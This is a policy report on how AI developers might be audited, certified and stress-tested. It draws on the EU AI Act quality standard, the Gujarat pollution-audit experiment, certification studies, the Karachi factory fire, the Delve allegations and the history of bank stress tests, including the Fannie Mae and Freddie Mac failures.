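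The two standards overlap, but the European one follows the law point by point. It requires a provider to have a strategy for complying with the Act, including the formal assessment that each high-risk system must pass before sale. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) notes that neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 covers this. Article 17 also requires procedures for testing systems, monitoring them after sale and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system can build on it, because the European standard includes a guide that maps the legal duties to that system, as BSI's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* explains.

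The AI Act also gives providers less freedom to decide which risks matter, because they must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights whatever their own objectives are. It sets no general limit on failure rates and requires only that the remaining risk be acceptable, so company B might have to defend its 5% limit to a regulator.

The European standard does not always involve an outside auditor, because providers may assess their own quality management systems for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring. The duties for the listed uses start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery follow in 2028. Frontier models are not high-risk systems in themselves and have separate rules, so a developer such as Anthropic comes under Article 17 only if it provides a high-risk system.

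Following the standard brings a legal benefit, so the people who write it have much influence over what the law means in practice. ANEC, a European consumer group, took part in writing EN 18286 and pressed for clear requirements. Outsiders may still find it hard to see who argued for what. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open.

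## What audits and certificates have shown in older industries

ISO/IEC 42001 has no record of outcomes yet, but in older industries researchers have compared some auditors' reports with what the factories were doing. To make this comparison, someone other than the auditor must measure again, for example by taking a new sample from the same chimney. The best study of this kind comes from the Indian state of Gujarat.

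### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat required the most polluting kinds of factory to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's smoke and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. The rules had safeguards that would seem reasonable in a plan for AI audits: audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and the board could strike off an auditor for filing false reports.

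Low audit prices suggested that the system was failing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (then about $800). Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

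Working with the board, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for two years. The other 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool instead of a fee from the plant.
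- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' readings earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in smoke, with 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 59% of plants over the limit. The auditors seem to have invented figures low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention.

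The table combines all the pollutants. The first two rows follow from the researchers' estimates. The other two are rough calculations from those estimates, assuming that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
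| Share of over-limit readings that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a reading the auditor passed was really within the limit | 66% | 92% |

Under the old rules, a clean reading was only about 1.5 times as likely to pass as a dirty one, so the regulator could learn little from a pass. Under the new rules, it was about 7 times as likely, and false passes fell by roughly 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones. An accreditor who examined only the firms' qualifications therefore could not have predicted which of their reports to believe.

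About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the gap, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings.

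The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions and most of them were still over the limit afterwards. These plants faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure notices or orders to cut off the plant's power, compared with under 10% for readings up to 1.5 times the limit. More honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

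Even under the new rules, around three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year, about the same share as under the old rules. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and the colleges checking them might learn to collude over a longer period.

### Why nobody can say which change worked

Every plant under the new rules got a randomly assigned auditor, the common pool and the repeat checks at the same time, so the experiment compares the whole package with no package. Testing every combination of the four changes would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few per group to give a clear answer.

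Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the parts would work well alone. If an auditor gets a higher fee but nobody checks the readings, the auditor can keep the extra money and go on making up figures. If colleges repeat the readings but plants still choose their auditors, auditors can win business by being known as lenient. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

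The bonus for accuracy is a partial exception because it started a year after the rest. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new rules, but not at the other plants. The bonus probably helped, but the researchers had also just shown each auditor how the formula scored their first year's readings, which might have made some of them more careful even without the money.

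A government could not cite Gujarat as evidence that one of these changes would work on its own, e.g. assigning auditors to AI companies while letting the companies negotiate the fee.

### Whether certified firms behave better

Certified firms may behave better because better firms are more likely to seek a certificate, which researchers call selection, or because getting certified improves firms. Suppose certification changes no firm's behaviour, and 60 of 100 careful firms get a certificate, compared with 20 of 100 careless ones. Then 75% of the certified firms are careful, against 33% of the rest, so a customer should still prefer a certified supplier. But if a government then required every firm to get certified, and every firm did, the certificate would no longer help the customer choose.

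Studies of ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, offer some evidence that certification improves how facilities behave. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for each facility's past emissions and legal record, and tried to correct for the fact that facilities choose whether to certify. In a companion study of nearly 3,700 facilities, Potoski and Prakash (2005) concluded that certified facilities also obeyed the law better than they would have without certification.

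This is encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001, because ISO 14001 also lets a company set many of its own targets. *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that ISO 14001 requires a system for working towards legal compliance, not compliance itself. However, statistical corrections for selection depend on assumptions that researchers cannot fully test, and later studies of ISO 14001 have had mixed results.

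*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies in California that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar companies that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster in sales, jobs and pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

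Levine and Toffel chose the comparison group by estimating how likely each company was to adopt the standard, based on its recorded characteristics. This method cannot account for unrecorded differences. For example, a company that has just decided to expand may get certified because large customers demand it, and would have grown anyway. The results are also strongest for business success and weakest for injuries, the outcome closest to the harms that worry people about AI.

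California's workplace safety agency inspects some workplaces at random. Levine, Toffel and a colleague found that these inspections reduced injuries and their costs without detectable harm to the businesses, according to ISHN's *Study*. Because the agency chose the workplaces at random, the result cannot be due to careful employers volunteering for inspection. But these were government inspectors with legal powers that private certifiers do not have.

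The least encouraging result comes from Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry created in 1989. Public opinion had turned against the industry, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The trade association made all its members adopt six codes of practice. Each company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to check it, and the association had not expelled anyone for failing.

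King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tracked 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions figures that American factories must report to the government, weighted by toxicity. When the programme began, member firms polluted more than non-members, after accounting for size and type of business. In the main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members, while total toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half.

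When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own earlier record, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, so they are cautious about claiming that the programme made members worse. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more fully. King and Lenox are more confident in saying that they found no sign of members improving faster than non-members. On average, customers would have been wrong to take membership as a sign of a clean company.

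The selection was partly in which firms belonged to the trade association, since existing members had to adopt the codes or leave. Dirtier firms had good reason to stay because they gained most from sharing a good reputation. The industry told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that it had since replaced the codes with a management system and added a security programme with outside verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that successful programmes tend to have impartial checks and some outside threat that pushes members to comply.

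Outside audits may explain why ISO 14001 worked and Responsible Care, which did not have them, failed. The Gujarat results fit this explanation, but the studies covered different firms, years and pollutants, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### A certified factory in Karachi

A certificate that is informative on average can still be badly wrong about a particular factory. On 20 August 2012 the Italian certifier RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a working-conditions standard that covers health and safety. On 11 September a fire there killed more than 250 people. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, an official report found no fire alarms, two permanently locked exits on the second floor, and an illegally built wooden mezzanine that burned quickly and blocked the stairs.

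The system that certified the factory was much like the one for AI certificates. Social Accountability International wrote the standard, a related body accredited certifiers, and RINA issued the certificate. RINA never visited the factory, but hired RI&CA, a company the accreditor had not accredited, to inspect it. After the fire, Social Accountability International and the accreditor said that RINA was solely responsible for its decisions at the factory, and RINA blamed the government for not following up inspections.

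RINA (2018) maintains that the factory met the standard when the auditors visited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions then changed. This could be true of the exits, which could have been locked after the audit. It is less convincing for the mezzanine, which would have to have been built after the audit. RINA says it cannot release the audit report for legal reasons, so outsiders cannot see what the inspectors recorded.

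Some workers' accounts suggest that managers staged the inspections. One man who had worked there for five years told the Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers appeared only when auditors visited. Other survivors said that managers threatened to dismiss them unless they lied about conditions. The campaign represents the victims' side, but its account is plausible because managers who know when auditors are coming have time to prepare.

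The German retailer KiK, the factory's main known customer, had already paid for outside audits. In its statement in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK says an independent auditor inspected the factory four times, until no fire safety problems were left, and that it placed its orders in good faith. The factory also passed the SA8000 audit, but these five inspections were not independent evidence if managers could prepare for each one in the same way.

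After the fire, the owners' lawyer cited the certificate as proof that they had run the factory properly, according to a newspaper article preserved by News Sniffer. The disaster shows how much can go wrong when someone other than the accredited firm inspects the building, though a single case cannot show how often SA8000 certificates are wrong.

### The accusations against Delve

A 2026 dispute concerns SOC 2 reports, which technology companies show to their customers. In these reports, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over matters such as data security. Delve, a startup that investors had valued at $300 million, sold software that helped companies get SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates quickly.

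In March 2026 an anonymous group of former customers accused the company of fraud. Writing as DeepDelver (2026), the group alleged in *Delve* that the company faked evidence and wrote conclusions for auditors who approved them without doing the work. Corporate Compliance Insights reported the group's claim that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors.

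Delve denies the accusations. It says that it does not issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve also says that customers could choose their own auditor and that the alleged fake evidence was templates to help them document their work, according to The American Bazaar.

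These remain allegations from anonymous people relying on a leaked spreadsheet. Auditors reuse standard wording, so similar reports are not proof of fraud. Identical descriptions of what an auditor tested and found at hundreds of companies would be harder to explain. Delve's reply is mostly about its own role and does not settle whether the auditors tested anything.

Whoever is right, the resemblance became visible only when somebody compared hundreds of these reports, so a customer who received one could not have noticed it. Regulators could make such comparisons routine by collecting audit reports in one place, which New York City does not do with its bias audits.

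### A market with few clients and few auditors

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, whereas there are only a handful of frontier AI developers and few auditors with the skills to examine them. An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team would lose about 7% of its work if one client left. An AI auditor with four equal clients would lose 25%, and so would have more reason to keep each client happy.

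Evidence from credit ratings suggests that it matters who pays the assessor. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Paying auditors from a common pool would remove the direct link between a client's satisfaction and the auditor's fee. But in a small industry, the same few companies would provide most of the money, so contributions would need to be compulsory. Otherwise, a large developer that disliked its audit could threaten to stop contributing.

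Randomly assigning auditors to frontier developers would be less effective than it was in Gujarat. If only three firms can audit a developer, the developer can get to know all three, and may hope to hire their staff later. Because a complicated company takes time to understand, Duflo and colleagues suggest that assigning an auditor for several years may be better in complex settings, though this gives the auditor and the company more time to become friendly.

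Repeat checks should transfer better to AI, at least for software tests. A second team could rerun a random 20% of the auditor's tests on a stored copy of the model, or draw its own sample from the company's logs. It should do this within every audit, because rechecking 20% of five audits would cover only one company. But a bonus for accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with the auditor's. Inspectors can measure the pollution from a chimney, whereas two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company's managers would delay a profitable launch for safety.

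Auditors in a small market may care more about their reputations, since everyone would soon hear about a bad audit. Duflo and colleagues accept that this may be true of concentrated markets, but think recent American history shows that it is not enough without a regulator.

The American nuclear industry is perhaps a closer parallel to AI than textile plants are. Like AI, it has few companies, and an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects them. King and Lenox cite research that credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Twice it passed its findings about a member to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. However, nuclear operators faced little competition, so a company that stopped to fix a problem did not lose customers to a rival. An AI developer that delays a model might lose customers, so it would probably need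 a stronger outside threat to make it stop.

AI also lacks the public records that made much of this research possible. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because American law required chemical plants to report their emissions every year, whether or not they belonged to the programme. AI developers publish no comparable figures on the harm they cause, so researchers could not yet repeat the study on companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

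## How bank stress tests work and when they have failed

Bank regulators use stress tests to estimate whether a bank that looks healthy today would survive a deep recession. A stress test calculates how much the bank would lose in a specified bad scenario and how much of its own money it would have left. The audits and certificates in older industries, by contrast, described how a factory was running when somebody inspected it. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (or Fed), has tested the largest American banks since 2009, and some researchers want similar tests for AI developers.

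### Capital and risk-weighted assets

A bank's capital is the value of what it owns minus what it owes. This capital belongs to the shareholders and absorbs losses first. If a bank has assets of $250 billion and owes $237.2 billion to depositors and other lenders, it can lose $12.8 billion before it owes more than it owns.

Some assets are more likely to lose value than others, so regulators compare capital with risk-weighted assets, in which safer assets count for less. Under the standard American rules, a US government bond counts for 0% of its value, a typical home mortgage for 50% and most business loans for 100%. Suppose the bank's $250 billion consists of $100 billion in government bonds, $100 billion in mortgages and $50 billion in business loans. Its risk-weighted assets are then $0 + $50 billion + $50 billion = $100 billion.

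Common equity tier 1 (CET1) is the most dependable kind of capital, mainly ordinary shares and past profits that the bank has kept. The main number in a stress test is

CET1 ratio = CET1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets.

If all the bank's capital is CET1, its CET1 ratio is 12.8%, although that capital is only about 5% of its total assets. The ratio therefore depends heavily on the risk weights, and a bank can lose money even on an asset with a risk weight of zero.

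### From a scenario to a capital requirement

The Federal Reserve describes a process in which the regulator does most of the work:

1. The Fed writes a scenario that sets out, quarter by quarter, what happens to unemployment, property prices, interest rates and other parts of the economy.
2. Each bank sends data on its loans, investments and finances, mostly in reports it already has to file.
3. The Fed puts the scenario and the data into its own models, which estimate the bank's losses and income.
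4. It calculates the bank's capital in each of nine quarters and finds the lowest CET1 ratio.
5. It uses the fall in the ratio to set how much capital the bank must hold in normal times.

Suppose a bank starts with 12.8 of CET1 capital per 100 of risk-weighted assets. By the worst quarter it has lost 6.0 on loans and other positions and earned 4.4 from its ordinary business. Ignoring taxes, dividends and changes in its assets, it has

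12.8 − 6.0 + 4.4 = 11.2.

The ratio has fallen by 1.6 percentage points. If the bank had earned only 2.4, the ratio would have fallen to 9.2%, so a mistake in predicting income can distort the result as much as a mistake in predicting losses.

The minimum CET1 ratio is 4.5%. As American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* explains, the Fed adds a stress capital buffer of at least 2.5% and, for the most important banks, a surcharge. The buffer is the projected fall in the ratio plus a year of planned dividends. If the bank in the example plans dividends worth 0.5 points, its buffer would be 2.1%, which is below the 2.5% floor, so it must hold 4.5 + 2.5 = 7.0%. A bank with the same dividends whose ratio fell by 4.5 points would have to hold 4.5 + 4.5 + 0.5 = 9.5%.

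A bank that falls below its capital requirement faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. A bad result can therefore cost shareholders money even if nobody has shown that the managers did anything wrong. A bad result in one of New York's bias audits has no such consequence.

### The 2026 test

In the 2026 scenario, a severe global recession raises US unemployment by 5.5 percentage points to 10%. House prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported in June that the 32 banks tested would together lose more than $708 billion, including roughly $200 billion on credit cards and $160 billion on business loans.

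Their combined CET1 ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2% in the fourth quarter and then recover to 12.7% by the ninth. Over the whole period, projected losses are about 5.6% of risk-weighted assets and projected income is about 5.7%, so they nearly cancel out. The ratio dips because more of the losses come early.

All 32 banks stayed above the minimum, so a pass did not distinguish one bank from another. The sizes of the falls were more informative, as these figures from the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* show:

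| Bank | CET1 ratio at the start | Lowest projected CET1 ratio | Share of loans lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Citizens | 11.2% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| Ally | 10.2% | 7.8% | 7.3% |
| JPMorgan Chase | 14.6% | 12.6% | 6.7% |
| Synchrony | 12.6% | 12.5% | 20.7% |
| Charles Schwab | 30.4% | 32.2% | 0.7% |

In the stress test, Synchrony, which issues credit cards, loses a fifth of its loans, but its capital ratio barely falls because it charges enough interest to cover the losses. First Citizens loses a much smaller share of its loans but earns less to offset the losses. Charles Schwab's capital ratio never falls below its starting point.

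These figures depend on the scenario and on some simplifying assumptions. For example, the Fed assumes that a bank's assets stay roughly the same throughout the recession. It also calculated trading losses from the positions that banks held on 17 October 2025, and using a different date could have changed the results.

The results do not change any bank's capital requirement. The Federal Reserve asked for public comment on its models in October 2025, and in February 2026 it voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it can calculate new ones with models that take the comments into account (Federal Reserve, 2026).

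### Why people believed the 2009 test

By early 2009 investors had little faith in the capital ratios banks reported, because these had given almost no warning of the financial crisis. In February the Treasury Secretary, Timothy Geithner, announced a stress test of the 19 largest American banking companies. In May the regulators published the results for each bank and said that ten needed to raise about $75 billion in total. Many investors found the results credible, and uncertainty about the banks fell.

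The law professor Kathryn Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, argues that regulators could be strict because public money was available, a reason that has little to do with the quality of the models. Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to rescue any bank that fell short and could not raise the money from investors. Without such backing, regulators are reluctant to announce that a bank is weak, because the announcement could cause a panic they cannot stop.

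*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, by the economists Frame, Gerardi and Willen, also describes this money as critical to the test's credibility. A regulator who is afraid to fail any bank will pass weak banks as well as strong ones, so investors who suspect this have no reason to be reassured by a pass. After the test, nine of the ten banks covered their shortfalls without new public money.

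Judge adds that the regulators could base the scenario on hardships the economy was already suffering, which made it easier to tell whether the test was realistic. It is harder to say how much the test contributed to the recovery, because the government was also guaranteeing bank debts and the Fed was lending on a huge scale. The audit reforms in Gujarat raise the same problem, since they also made several changes at once.

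### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

An earlier American stress test had failed badly. Congress created two companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to support the mortgage market by buying home loans from lenders or guaranteeing them against default. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgages.

A 1992 law created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and required it to design a stress test. Each company had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad conditions in housing and interest rates, plus another 30% of that amount for management and operational risks. OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the test. When it came into force in 2002, Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded, in an article for a series called *Fannie Mae Papers*, that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively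 zero" risk of insolvency.

Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters the test was in force, the last ending on 30 June 2008. On 6 September the government judged them insolvent and put them into conservatorship, which gave a regulator control of them. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

Frame and colleagues, who worked at two of the Fed's regional banks, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. They found two main faults.

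First, OFHEO used loans made between 1979 and 1997 to estimate how often borrowers default, and it never updated the estimates. In that data, people who borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as people who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were about 16 times as likely. During the crisis, actual defaults were four to five times what OFHEO's model predicted.

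The second was a mild scenario. OFHEO took its path of house prices from a group of southern states between 1984 and 1993. Prices fell by 11% from peak to trough, compared with almost 18% in the real crash. Worse, OFHEO assumed that prices would rise slightly for the first ten quarters. This made the test mildest when it should have been harsh, because new mortgages become more likely to default in their first few years.

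Frame and colleagues then calculated when different versions of the test would have given a warning, which they defined as the first time projected losses exceeded the legal minimum capital for the companies' guarantees (0.45% of the loans).

| Model of defaults | House prices | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | OFHEO's scenario | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Updated every quarter | OFHEO's scenario | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
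| OFHEO's original | The real crash | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated, with extra information such as credit scores and unemployment | The real crash | By the third quarter of 2006 |

OFHEO could have achieved the result in the second row, because that version needed only data available at the time. The last row relies on hindsight, since nobody in 2006 knew how house prices would move. Frame and colleagues criticise OFHEO for starting a stress scenario with rising prices, but not for failing to foresee the full crash, which surprised most of the market.

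Even the best version implied that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital at all. This was because OFHEO tested only the loans the companies already had. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so an earlier test could not have included them. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 not to model future loans because any assumptions about them would be speculative. That was true, but leaving the loans out amounted to assuming that they would not harm the companies.

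The perfect record also depended on the companies' own accounts. Even a regulator that builds its own model has to trust or check the numbers that go into it. In 2005 OFHEO made Fannie Mae correct its accounting. According to the revised figures, the company had fallen short of a separate legal minimum in 2002 and 2003, and had barely met the stress test's requirement in 2003.

OFHEO had reasons to leave the test unchanged. The law required it to publish enough detail for anyone with the data to run the test, and it published every equation, so changing the model required a formal rule change. Congress also controlled its budget. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and after OFHEO began investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, the agency's initial budget for 2005 was conditional on replacing its director. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, OFHEO took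 no fees from clients who could choose another assessor, but the companies it supervised could still put pressure on it.

### Dexia and Silicon Valley Bank

Dexia, a bank based in Belgium and France, passed a Europe-wide stress test in July 2011. Its projected capital ratio under stress was 10.4%, more than twice the 5% it needed. Less than three months later, the Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments had to break it up and guarantee its borrowing.

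Dexia had financed long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, and other banks became unwilling to lend to it because they worried about its government bonds from countries such as Greece. The European test measured capital and did not simulate lenders withdrawing their money. It also did not include a default by a European government, although investors feared that most at the time. Europe had no common rescue fund comparable to the American one of 2009, and testing for a default might have alarmed investors even more.

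Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank that served technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. At the end of 2022, it had about $15 billion of unrecognised losses on bonds it planned to hold until they matured, nearly as much as its total equity. When customers learned that it was selling other bonds at a loss, they tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day.

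The Fed had never run its stress test on SVB, which had grown quickly and was not due for one until 2024. The bank's collapse is sometimes given as an example of a failed stress test, but it shows instead that the test covered too few banks, since it left out one whose failure caused a wider panic.

SVB might well have passed the test anyway. In the Fed's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023, interest rates fell, which would have made SVB's bonds more valuable. The rules also let banks of its size leave unrealised losses on bonds out of their capital, and the test did not simulate a run by depositors. The Fed would have needed at least one scenario with rising rates to find the problem. The Fed's 2026 scenario again has falling rates, with the ten-year government bond yield dropping by 1.8 percentage points.

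### Should banks see the test in advance?

For years the Fed published general descriptions of its models but held back details that would let banks calculate their own results. Banking groups sued in December 2024, seeking more openness and more influence over the test. The Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to publish documentation of its models and the scenarios every year, and to invite comments on the scenarios and on any material change to the models before using them.

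The Fed's board approved the changes by six votes to one in September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will also average each bank's results over two years, so if the projected fall in a bank's capital ratio went from 3 points one year to 5 the next, its buffer would reflect a fall of 4. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍) reports that averaging starts in 2028 and that the Fed expects it to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. The drawback is that a bank whose risks suddenly increase gets an extra year before the whole increase counts.

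Fairness is a good argument for publishing stress-test models. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, each percentage point added to its capital requirement means another $10 billion of capital, so it seems reasonable to let the bank see how the Fed arrived at the number. Publication may also help outsiders find mistakes. Frame and colleagues could work out what was wrong with OFHEO's model because OFHEO had published it, but they did so years after the collapse, and publication had not led anyone to fix the model while it was in use.

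Michael Barr, who previously led the Fed's bank supervision, cast the only vote against the changes. When the Fed first proposed them, Barr (2025) warned in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that the test could become "an ossified exercise that will provide illusory comfort". He expected banks to game the test and the Fed to choose less conservative models.

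A bank could game a published model by moving into loans whose risk the model underestimates. Suppose the model predicts losses of 3% on one kind of property loan and 9% on another, but the first kind has become riskier since the Fed built the model, and both would really lose 9%. A bank that moves $10 billion from the second kind to the first cuts its projected losses by $600 million without becoming any safer. If many banks do the same, they will all be exposed to the same error in the model.

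The history of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac supports Barr's worry about rigidity more than his worry about gaming. Frame and colleagues argue that full disclosure discouraged OFHEO from improving its model and turned the test into a compliance exercise. They also say that disclosure would have allowed the companies to take risks that the model missed, but they do not show that the companies chose loans to exploit this. The Fed is better placed than OFHEO was to update its models, because it does not depend on Congress for its budget and has changed its models often. Still, a public comment period before each major change will slow it down.

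One reply to the concern about gaming, quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, is that examiners can watch for suspicious changes in what banks hold and make them keep enough capital. This works only if examiners notice the changes and act on them. Under the proposal, the Fed would also test banks' balance sheets as they stood on 30 September instead of 31 December. The stated purpose was to make time for comments, but the change would also give some protection against gaming that doesn't depend on examiners. If the draft scenario comes out in October, as it did in 2025, banks will see it too late to rearrange their balance sheets for that year's test. They could still prepare for the models, which may change little from one year to the next.

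The Fed could instead publish each year's models after the test. Critics could still look for errors, and banks would at least have to guess what the Fed would change.

### The review of banks' own planning

A capital estimate is based mostly on what a bank owns and earns, and is a poor measure of how well its managers run it. The Fed's 2026 projections allow for some management failures by including $211 billion of operational losses from events such as fraud, lawsuits and computer breakdowns, but the Fed calculates these losses with models rather than by judging whether a particular bank's managers are honest or careful. OFHEO's method was even cruder, since it added the same 30% for both companies.

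For most of the 2010s, the Fed also carried out a qualitative review, which came much closer to judging the organisation. Large banks had to run their own stress tests and submit capital plans. Examiners looked at how a bank identified its risks, whether its data and models were reliable, and whether its directors questioned the results. The Fed could reject a plan even if the bank had enough capital. In 2014 Citigroup passed the numerical test, but the Fed rejected its plan, partly because the bank was poor at projecting losses in some of its international operations. As a result, Citigroup could not go ahead with the larger dividend and share buybacks it had planned.

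Banks complained that the standards were unclear and the outcome unpredictable. The complaint was reasonable, because two examiners are more likely to disagree about the quality of a bank's planning than about its capital ratio. In 2019 the Fed stopped rejecting plans on qualitative grounds for most banks, and it phased out the power for the rest over the next few years. Examiners still assess capital planning as part of ordinary supervision, but a weakness no longer causes a bank to publicly fail the annual test. Judge notes that banks' own tests still provide separate evidence about the quality of their risk management.

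Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, would go further. He wants the Fed to stop using the test to set capital requirements and to use it more flexibly to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and make them correct problems. This would probably reveal more about banks, but it would give the Fed's staff more discretion and banks less certainty.

A qualitative review also helps only if someone acts on it. The Fed's inquiry into SVB found that Fed examiners had identified serious weaknesses in the bank's risk management. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks.

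Even a good capital plan depends on managers doing what they promised in a crisis, such as cutting dividends to save money. Many large American banks kept paying dividends well into 2008 as their losses grew. Limits on dividends now apply automatically when a bank falls below its capital requirement, so the Fed does not have to rely on managers to make those cuts.

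## Adapting stress tests to AI companies

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to stress-test AI developers. There are proposals for such tests, and some related exercises that test something else.

People use "AI stress test" to mean three things. Engineers mean giving a model difficult or hostile inputs to see when it fails. Financial regulators mean checking whether banks could cope with trouble caused by AI. The phrase can also mean testing how an AI developer would behave if it ran short of money or had a serious accident. Only this last kind would give much evidence of whether the developer keeps its promises under strain.

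### Tests of models and of banks

Britain has plans for the first two kinds. Harriet Rees, an executive at Starling Bank who advises the government on AI in finance, has proposed a common testing regime for the general-purpose models that banks buy, according to The Global Treasurer. Under it, banks would no longer each have to examine the same model. But a model could pass even if its developer was close to bankruptcy or hiding an accident.

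The second kind has gone further. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs, urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to test how financial firms would cope with market shocks triggered by automated systems, as Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reported. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. But in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), she agreed that stress tests were valuable and said the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests.

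In October the Bank of England was considering AI turmoil for its next test of the whole financial system, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). In November it confirmed that its 2027 operational stress test would include a frontier AI scenario, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

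These exercises test financial firms. According to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, important financial firms take part voluntarily, and institutions the Bank does not regulate can join as observers and advisers. OpenAI could therefore advise on a scenario without taking the test.

The British government could give financial regulators some power over an AI developer by designating it a critical third party, meaning a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system. In April 2026 Breeden wrote that the government had not yet designated any company. Even if it designated a developer, the regulators would be concerned with interruptions to the services that banks use. A developer could provide excellent service to banks while breaking its promises about dangerous models.

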